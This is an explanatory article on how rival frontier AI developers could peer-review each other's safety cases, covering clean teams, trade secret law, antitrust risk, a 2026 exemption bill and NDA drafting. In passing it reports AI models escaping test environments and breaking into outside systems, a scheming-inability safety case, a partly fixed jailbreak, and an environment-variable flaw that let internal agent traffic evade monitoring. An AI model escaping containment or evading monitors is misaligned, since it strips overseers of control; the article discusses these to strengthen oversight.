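# Confidential intermediaries and clean teams for sharing sensitive information between rival firms

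## Why rival AI developers might review each other, and what they keep secret

Confidential intermediaries and clean teams let competing firms use one another's sensitive information while keeping it away from the people who could exploit it. A clean team is a small, named group whose members take no part in competitive decisions. They may read a rival's documents but pass on only vetted summaries. A confidential intermediary is a neutral body that receives confidential information from several rivals and releases only what its rules allow. Merging companies use clean teams to plan their combination before the deal closes. Pilots report near misses to a neutral body, and banks warn each other of cyberattacks through a shared center. Nondisclosure agreements, anonymized benchmarks, cryptographic methods and outside inspectors serve similar purposes.

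Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may soon need similar arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Their leaders have begun to accept that outsiders should check their safety work. Peer review would go further by having experts from rival companies examine a developer's safety claims and practices, either directly or through a shared body.

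### From outside audits to peer review

Most of today's outside reviewers are not rivals. They have typically tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that third parties should have secure access to nonpublic information so that they can evaluate a developer's practices and verify its claims. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. This was the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer, according to Charnock and colleagues. By October, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, as Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).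 In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, none of which competes to build frontier models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Reviews between competitors have been more limited. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but focused on models that were already publicly available (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves.

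A hypothetical case with five developers, A to E, shows what such a review would involve. B has trained a model that it has not released and has written a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This safety case covers use by B's own engineers, and it argues that the model will not act against its operators and that B would notice if it did. The supporting file contains test results, a description of B's monitoring, a report on an earlier version that escaped its test environment, notes on training, and a launch date. It also describes a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that B's testers found last month and have only partly fixed. A, C, D and E want to know whether the safety case is sound, because they may be about to rely on the same kind of safeguard and because an accident at B could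 lead regulators to crack down on all five.

B's document will probably be less rigorous than an aircraft certification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### What a developer misses in its own work

A company that assesses its own safety case wants it to pass, and the people who wrote it already believe it. The best evidence of the problems this causes comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not do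 severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a working understanding of its own situation to do this, and that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

The reviewers disputed the premise that a model would need stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, nobody hid anything, but a single change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed. A model with the same access might not need stealth either. The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini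 did poorly on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

Barrett and colleagues held the document to the standard of a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide anything or had written it as exploratory research, so DeepMind deserves some allowance. Still, they found these weaknesses without any secret information, which suggests that reviewers can offer a good deal of useful criticism without it. Lack of access did limit other parts of their review. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they supplied a definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident). They also did not know whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

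Some faults can't be seen from outside a company. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) caused the company's systems to misclassify the traffic of internal agents, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

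A rival's engineers can help here. People at A who have built a monitoring system for their own agents know how such systems break, and have probably broken one themselves. Similar failures also recur across companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models during security tests, and news outlets reported one by a Meta model. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is hard to do without knowing in detail what went wrong.

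Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies already read rivals' public reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but that these reports seldom have enough detail. Private sharing between labs "has been tried", Cotra adds, and is very difficult in practice. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, would rather see companies and evaluators publish far more. Publication has a large advantage over peer review between labs because it brings in scientists whose backgrounds and incentives differ from those of lab employees. Reviewers from one lab can catch a blind spot peculiar to another, but they may well share one that is common across the industry. Peer review makes most sense for evidence that a lab cannot publish, and even then as a supplement to independent reviewers.

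### The best-qualified and least trusted reviewers

Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise, including a sense of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out equity in the company under review. A rival's employees cannot easily offer both. If engineers at company A review company B's safety case, they have the expertise, but they also stand to gain if B does badly, and rejecting the safety case may delay B by months. They also have a less obvious reason to be lenient, because A will want its own safety case approved some day and B's employees will be on that panel. No one has run enough of these reviews to say which bias would be stronger.

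More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations have signed a rule that would exclude rivals altogether. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that organizations which embed evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or have other significant commercial business with them. That would rule out an industry body owned by the five developers as well as a visit from A's staff.

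Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who say that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. Measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the companies want these precautions for evaluators from nonprofits, they will want much stricter ones for engineers who already work for a competitor.

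### What the law treats as a trade secret

Much of what B would hesitate to show is a trade secret, a status B can destroy by its own conduct. Under the U.S. Code (2021), financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information in any form can qualify if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, lists actual secrecy as a separate element. It adds that facts an employee has merely memorized can qualify, and distinguishes them from the employee's personal skills.

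In European law, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) similarly defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A combination can be secret even if each component is familiar, so an AI training recipe can be secret even if it consists of known techniques in an unusual order.

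Careless disclosure can defeat a trade secret claim in two ways. First, if B emails its training notes to four rivals with no terms attached, it will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that cannot show this may lose protection, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* warns. Second, the information may stop being secret. The Directive measures secrecy "within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question", and in an industry of five developers that circle is very small. Once A, C, D and E all know a method, B could have trouble arguing that it is not generally known within that circle. Disclosure to named individuals under a duty of confidence is much safer on both counts.

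Protection has limits even when B does everything right. Independent discovery is a lawful way to acquire a trade secret, according to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*. If A's researchers arrive at B's method six months after a review, B would find it very hard to prove whether they found it themselves or a colleague who took part in the review had hinted, even just by a facial expression, which of ten ideas to try first.

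### Three harms, with different remedies

A rival may learn a secret during a review. The developer under review then loses the lead it paid for, and it alone bears the loss. One remedy is a clean team, which limits who reads the material. Two others limit what those readers may do afterwards. A use restriction allows shared information to serve only stated purposes, and a cooling-off period bars a reviewer from working on competing projects for a set time.

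Rivals may coordinate their conduct. If the other four learn B's launch date, each can time its own release around it, even if nobody steals anything. This harms customers, so neither B's consent nor a nondisclosure agreement between the companies fixes it. Even a safety measure can raise the problem. Felstead points out that a joint pause in development could count as an agreement to restrict output under antitrust law. The remedy is to keep prices, plans and dates out of the exchange and have each company make its own decisions.

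Dangerous knowledge may spread to people who do not compete with B but could use its jailbreak to cause harm, and a hacker can steal it even from an honest reviewer. Fewer copies, strong security, a description that omits the working details, and a fix before wider release all reduce this risk. Keeping reviewers on site also helps because, as Charnock and colleagues note, remote access often exposes credentials over the internet. But if the same jailbreak works on A's models, keeping it secret leaves A's users at risk until somebody tells A.

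A remedy for one risk can worsen another. Publishing everything would reduce concern about private coordination, but it would also reveal B's secrets and help attackers. A clean team at A can keep B's training method from A's research managers, but it adds one more place from which the jailbreak could leak.

### Six classes of information

B's file contains six kinds of information, which differ in how useful they are to a reviewer and how much harm a leak would do.

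| Class | How much a reviewer needs it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions: B's claims and the outline of the argument | Essential, since these are what the review tests | Little; B could publish most of them |
| Incidents: the escape from the test environment, near misses | High; an incident tests safeguards in ways B did not plan | Reputation and legal exposure; some details help attackers |
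| Evaluations: test methods, questions, transcripts, scores | High; scores alone do not reveal whether a test measures the right thing | Moderate; scores hint at capabilities, and leaked questions can spoil a test |
| Safeguards and their flaws: monitors, filters, the jailbreak | High for the design and for the existence of flaws; lower for the exact recipe | Severe, and possibly for other developers and the public as well as B |
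| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Selective; some safety claims concern training itself | Severe for B and hard to reverse; dangerous capabilities also threaten the public |
| Commercial plans: launch date, prices, customers | Almost none | Lost advantage for B, and a risk of coordination among all five |

Commercial plans are the easy case, and B should remove them. But the reviewer still needs to know who will use the model, for what, and under whose oversight. Barrett and colleagues could not judge DeepMind's case properly without those facts. B can provide them without saying when it will sell the model or at what price.

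An incident report that merely embarrasses B fits the definition of a trade secret poorly, so B cannot count on trade secret law to keep it confidential. A court may also order B to hand over a report that it has kept from the public. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which had to produce in litigation a forensic report that a security consultant had prepared after a breach.

The training row is the difficult one, because testing the finished model is not enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about a model that might subvert its developers. The first is that training gave the model no incentive to do so. The others concern test results, behavior inside the company, and whether subversive reasoning would be detected. A reviewer could check much of the list from transcripts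 and monitoring records, but checking the claim about incentives requires some knowledge of what B rewarded during training, which is close to the core of B's product. Reuters reports the same conflict in existing reviews, where evaluators need some of the information that labs regard as crucial intellectual property in order to judge risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

A developer can partly solve this problem by showing the sensitive evidence to very few people and telling everyone else that it exists. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) points to medical ethics boards and classified peer review, in which a small trusted group examines details that others never see. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer who withholds evidence say so and explain what part the evidence plays in the argument. Then C, D and E would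 at least know which steps of B's case they are taking on trust.

### Why AI is a hard case

Arrangements from other industries rest on assumptions that may not hold among A to E. The first problem is that there are only five firms. If B sends in an incident report and a neutral body circulates it without B's name, A still knows that it came from one of four firms. One unusual detail about hardware or a product may identify B. The number of firms may not grow. Felstead cites a RAND analysis that finds features of a natural monopoly in the market for the large models on which other products run, though others dispute how concentrated the industry is.

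These firms pay heavily to hire each other's staff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. Charnock and colleagues conclude from such mobility that an evaluator under a strict cooling-off period may be less of a risk than B's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor directly. That comparison works for METR but works badly for peer review, because A's reviewer goes back to A when the review ends, and a cooling-off period would force A to do without one of its better engineers.

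Some valuable knowledge is also very short. A training method may take a thousand people to develop but only one sentence to pass on, such as which kind of data to use first or which expensive step turned out to be unnecessary. It is hard to establish how much of a developer's lead consists of such knowledge, since the best examples are secret. Plenty of know-how surely comes from long practice and could not be absorbed by a visitor in a week. But the flaw that METR found at Anthropic, which came down to one variable and one wrong label, shows how short an important fact can be. Logged document rooms and rules about returning papers offer little protection for such a short fact. It becomes residual knowledge, which a reviewer remembers and cannot help using after returning the documents.

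Finally, both secrets and reviews go out of date quickly. Developers keep fine-tuning their models, giving them new tools and permissions, and changing the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessment to be continuous, with public reports at least every quarter. Rapid change helps B in one respect, because a secret that will be out of date in a year needs protection for only a year. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait the same length of time before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But rapid change mostly makes the review harder. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of comments on a published document, without having to negotiate access or satisfy lawyers. In that time, B could have changed the model, the monitors or both.

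## Checking an exchange against antitrust law

Antitrust law applies to a safety review as it does to any other meeting between competitors, even if developer B agrees to be reviewed. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two ways, as Felstead explains. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

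The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but so do state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can win three times their losses. A lenient administration in Washington therefore removes only part of the risk.

### How a lawyer tests an exchange

Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, and the companies then have to show a benefit. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have obtained the benefit in a less restrictive way. A lawyer who checks a proposed exchange in advance asks whether there is an agreement, what information the companies exchange, how old and specific it is, who receives it, how concentrated the market is and what benefit the companies claim.

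An agreement can be informal. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes accounted for about 90 percent of shipments from plants in the Southeast. On request, they told each other the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and each expected the same in return. They had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court held that the reciprocal exchange was itself concerted action and broke the law because it tended to stabilize prices. Five developers who sign a review protocol have plainly agreed to exchange information, but A and B have made no such agreement if A reads a safety case that B published on its own initiative.

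European law reaches further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors presume that a company which receives a rival's strategic information and stays in the market will use it. A could rebut this presumption by objecting openly or reporting the matter to the authorities, but not by pointing out that it had only listened.

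The content of the exchange matters most. *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard makers who called competitors to check whether they had offered the discounts that customers described. The Supreme Court held that exchanging price information is not automatically illegal and that the outcome depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Current prices are the most dangerous to exchange, followed closely by costs, output and future products. The European guidelines treat some exchanges as inherently harmful, including those about pricing intentions and future product features that matter to consumers. B's method for detecting a misbehaving agent is much less commercially sensitive than any of these, although some customers choose a model for its reliability.

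*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows why the age and detail of shared data matter. An employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had exchanged data on the pay of managers and professionals. A federal appeals court allowed the lawsuit to continue, without deciding whether the companies were liable. It considered old data safer than current data, and aggregated data safer than data about particular firms or jobs. The companies had allegedly shared future salary budgets, met to discuss the data and kept it from their employees, all of which counted against them.

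Peer review needs recent information about a single identified company, so old or aggregated data would be of little use to B's reviewers. They can't assess an average of five safety cases, and a safety case for a model that B retired two years ago reveals little about the current one. The designers of a peer review therefore have to concentrate on leaving out sensitive content and limiting who reads the rest.

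Market concentration also counts against the developers, because each of the only five companies can watch the other four and react to what they do. Their best reply is that frontier models differ in ability and reliability and change every few months, which makes it harder for sellers to settle on a common policy. Cardboard boxes were interchangeable, so a seller who knew a rival's quote only had to match it. A court might accept that distinction, but the developers would be unwise to depend on it.

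Whether an exchange is lawful can depend on who receives the information. A test score for an unreleased model does little harm if it goes to a neutral evaluator, but it could be very useful to A's head of product. The European guidelines accept clean teams and independent trustees as safeguards. American enforcers expect similar separation even between merging companies, and they have sued some for sharing plans before closing. Publication can also help, because B's rivals gain less of an advantage over B's customers if the customers receive the same summary.

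Finally, the companies must identify a benefit to competition and show that they need the exchange to achieve it. Peer review could plausibly improve products by making models safer, and could help customers compare suppliers. European law requires that the exchange bring a real improvement, give consumers a fair share of it, restrict competition no more than is indispensable and leave substantial competition in the market. The reviewers do not need B's launch date or price list to achieve these benefits, so sharing them would fail the test.

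### Why safety is a limited defense

The main obstacle for developers who defend an exchange as a way to prevent a catastrophe is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The society's ethics code prohibited competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without denying that bad engineering can kill people, the justices held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a court applying the rule of reason may not ask whether competition is good in a particular industry.

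The developers therefore have to be careful about what they claim. They can argue that reviewers find faults and that each company then sells a safer model, because that is an argument about better products. If they argue that competition makes them rush and so they should compete less, they are making the engineers' argument. Supporters of a coordinated pause usually make the same argument, so they face the same problem.

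Frontier AI may still be different. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developers. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football's limits on televised games, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreed rules. But the NCAA still lost, and AI developers already sell their models without agreeing on any rules.

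### The six classes under the test

Under the test, the items in B's file rank somewhat differently than they would under trade secret law. An incident report that would embarrass B raises few antitrust problems, while a date that B plans to announce next week could be the most dangerous item in the file.

| Class | Antitrust risk | What a careful lawyer would require |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | Low | Reviewers comment on the argument and do not vote on release |
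| Incidents | Usually low; higher if a report describes an unreleased product | B removes product plans and customer names |
| Evaluations | Moderate; scores for an unreleased model show rivals what B will soon sell | Reviewers see the scores, and A's managers see only the finding |
| Safeguards and their flaws | Low for a warning; high for a pact on which safeguards to offer | Each developer chooses its own fix |
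| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | High; rivals could redirect or abandon their own research | Only a clean team or neutral body sees them, and only where a safety claim depends on them |
| Commercial plans | Very high | B leaves them out |

Sharing training methods can weaken competition in research as well as expose B's secret, even if the firms share no price information. If A learns that B has nearly solved a problem, A may give up on its own approach, and customers lose an alternative they never knew about. If all five firms learn that none of them is working on a certain product, they all face less pressure to develop it.

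Discussing safeguards can become an antitrust problem if developers agree on a common level. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over technical meetings at which they and Daimler had agreed, in effect, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Members of an AI panel could do something similar by agreeing that none of them would offer stronger monitoring than the others. A warning that a certain filter fails is very different, because each developer remains free to build a better one.

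Good motives do not make an agreement on price legal. Felstead imagines two developers who agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can keep paying for safety research. A court could find the agreement illegal without considering the research.

### Reviewing a safety case without agreeing to delay

Suppose A's engineers conclude that B's monitoring would probably miss a model that was working against its operators. They tell B, and B postpones the launch. B has made its own decision with better information. Suppose instead all five had promised beforehand not to launch a model until the panel approved it. The reviewers might reach the same conclusion from the same documents, but B's rivals would now control when B's product reaches customers.

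The clearest account of where the line falls comes from Felstead's analysis of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and others like it. The other developers receive notice and pause similar work of their own. Everyone resumes once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry very different legal risks:

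- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could treat this as a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se.
- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but B's failed test still stops work at A.
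- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it are not conspiring.

As Felstead points out, the contract's commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause credible, but they also prove that the companies had an agreement, which makes the contract risky under antitrust law. A purely voluntary pause is legally safe, but a developer that stops alone may fall behind.

OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead notes that the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two would then have an arrangement under which one of them stops competing.

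An industry body would face the same problem. The brokerage regulator on which Demis Hassabis modeled his proposal operates under a federal statute and the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private body owned by five AI developers would have neither. It could still publish a finding that B's evidence does not support B's claim. It should avoid ordering B to wait, and its members should avoid discussing what they will do if B goes ahead.

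### Official guidance and two existing routes

American companies have less official guidance on these questions than they had in 2000, when the Justice Department and the FTC issued their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how the agencies analyzed joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm, including research projects that left at least three comparable independent efforts outside. A joint project between two of the five developers might have qualified, but one that included all five could not.

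The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Felstead, they said the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and, according to ProMarket, highlighted emerging technologies and data sharing as areas of concern.

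The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its comment specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that unclear law does the most harm by leading companies to shrink, delay or abandon collaborations. It pointed to the 2025 evaluation in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. Unclear law may have limited that evaluation, but the two companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models from each other.

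Schnabel and Crane note in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026. The agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they jointly declared that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress added a statutory exemption the following year.

The developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A favorable letter would reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not stop a state or a customer from suing. Schnabel and Crane add that a reply often takes months, which is far too slow for a newly discovered jailbreak. The delay matters much less for a standing review program, because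 the developers could submit its rules once, before it starts.

A second option is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the agencies, the Act also limits a successful plaintiff to actual rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks that a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, since the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause.

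Contributors to Just Security consider the Act generally unavailable for AI security work because researchers often need to talk without a formal contract. That objection is fair for engineers who want to call a counterpart at another company that afternoon, but peer review needs a written agreement anyway to cover confidentiality, access and the reviewers' later work.

### The bill of July 2026

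On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced an exemption written for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect exchanges of information and assistance about certain risks. Under stricter conditions, it would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI development. It covers six risks:

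- A covered nation (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distills, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. To distill a model is to train another one on its outputs.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or its operators lose control of it, with a likely significant impact on security or public health.
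- AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee, contain or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or greatly helps to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a covered nation.

B's safety case fits the list well because it argues that the model will not act against its operators. The jailbreak fits only if it could lead to one of the listed harms, such as help with a weapon. Bad medical advice and ordinary fraud are not on the list, so a panel that reviewed everything in B's file would probably do some work that the exemption doesn't cover.

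The companies must also act for an "exclusive purpose", though the bill allows other purposes if they account for only an insubstantial part of what the companies do. An exchange about a broken monitor could easily meet that standard. It is harder for an agreed delay to do so, because every developer that is running behind gains from a pause, even if it sincerely worries about safety.

Under the bill, a company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The bill does not define "reasonable". A clean team is an obvious candidate for such a control, though a small developer may struggle to find qualified people who take no part in competitive decisions. Requiring the company to limit misuse is realistic, because its engineers will remember some of what they read.

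The bill's exemption is an affirmative defense, so a customer could still sue, and the developers would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill allows. They would therefore want records of who attended, why each document was necessary and what happened to it afterwards. They would still fear long litigation, but they would have a much better defense than they have now. The bill borrows its definition of antitrust law from the 2015 cybersecurity statute, so the exemption would also cover state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. No agency guidance could do that, though the bill would not bind the European Commission.

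Before coordinating a delay, the companies must give the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or limit on the delay's length. The notice is exempt from public disclosure. Felstead had suggested a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process for pauses, and the bill is noticeably weaker on all three points.

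The protection for exchanging information does not apply to price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The Attorney General may seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defense. Even if they prove it, the Attorney General may stop them by showing that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

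Earlier drafts gave enforcers more power. Latta's June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the FTC as well and let either agency seek an injunction against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". It protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. The July bill also protects the agreement to delay.

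The sponsors also tried to put the exemption into the annual defense bill. Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment, which the Senate ordered to lie on the table, a routine way of holding it for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, July 13). In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the legislation was now part of the defense bill. It also described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Neither report establishes whether the final text will include it. There is no sign that the exemption had become law by early December 2026, so developers should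 plan around current law.

### The dispute over an exemption

Supporters of new legislation argue mainly that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. According to Felstead, Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that regulators should issue guidance on permissible safety coordination. Felstead adds that a company's general counsel has to consider the prospect of years of litigation, even if the company would eventually win. Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, report that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions.

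Schnabel and Crane's most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption, but he identified a specific topic they had avoided, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about uncertainty. Schnabel and Crane concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage the companies from cooperating.

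The companies disagree about what they need. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google as an endorser of the bill, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal. He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

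Others doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects an established company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from outside the administration, call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks.

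The suspicion is reasonable when companies want to slow down together, because a pause among the leaders could protect their position, and the public would find it hard to tell whether the delay was prudent or self-serving. It is much less reasonable when companies exchange incident reports, because each company would still be free to release whatever it likes.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) fall between these camps, opposing a formal exemption but welcoming guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. This expert preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can amend guidance more easily. At least one would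 accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

The Chamber had asked about the hardest case, agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and most of the experts thought that even these could be handled under existing law. Peer review should be much easier to handle. The five developers could test this by asking the Justice Department for a business review of a written protocol that covers safety evidence, keeps it with a clean team and leaves each company to make its own release decisions. If the Department would not clear even that protocol, the case for legislation would be much stronger.

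## Writing a nondisclosure agreement

Before an engineer from A opens B's safety case, the companies will need a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of confidential information promises not to pass it on and to use it only for agreed purposes. The NDA also gives B evidence that it took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. B will want both A and the engineer to sign, because A would profit from a breach and has the money to pay damages.

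B's lawyers could probably send a standard NDA the same day, but it would suit a sales meeting better than a safety review, where the recipient is a rival whose job is to reach conclusions that B may dislike.

### What counts as confidential, and who may see it

B's lawyers will want the agreement to define confidential information as everything the reviewer sees or hears, along with any notes and conclusions based on it. They have a good reason, since an engineer may explain a monitoring system at a whiteboard without labeling anything confidential. But if the definition includes conclusions, the reviewer can't tell anyone that B's monitoring doesn't work. The reviewer would want B to mark its confidential documents, confirm in writing which spoken remarks were confidential, and leave the overall verdict out of the definition.

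NDAs usually exclude information that is public, that the recipient already had, or that the recipient develops independently. A needs the last exclusion because its researchers work on the same problems as B's, and the exclusion worries B for the same reason. Before the review starts, A could deposit dated, sealed descriptions of its relevant projects with an outside lawyer. A could then prove what it already knew, and B could expose a false claim of prior knowledge. The deposit would not settle who deserves credit for an idea that A has six months later.

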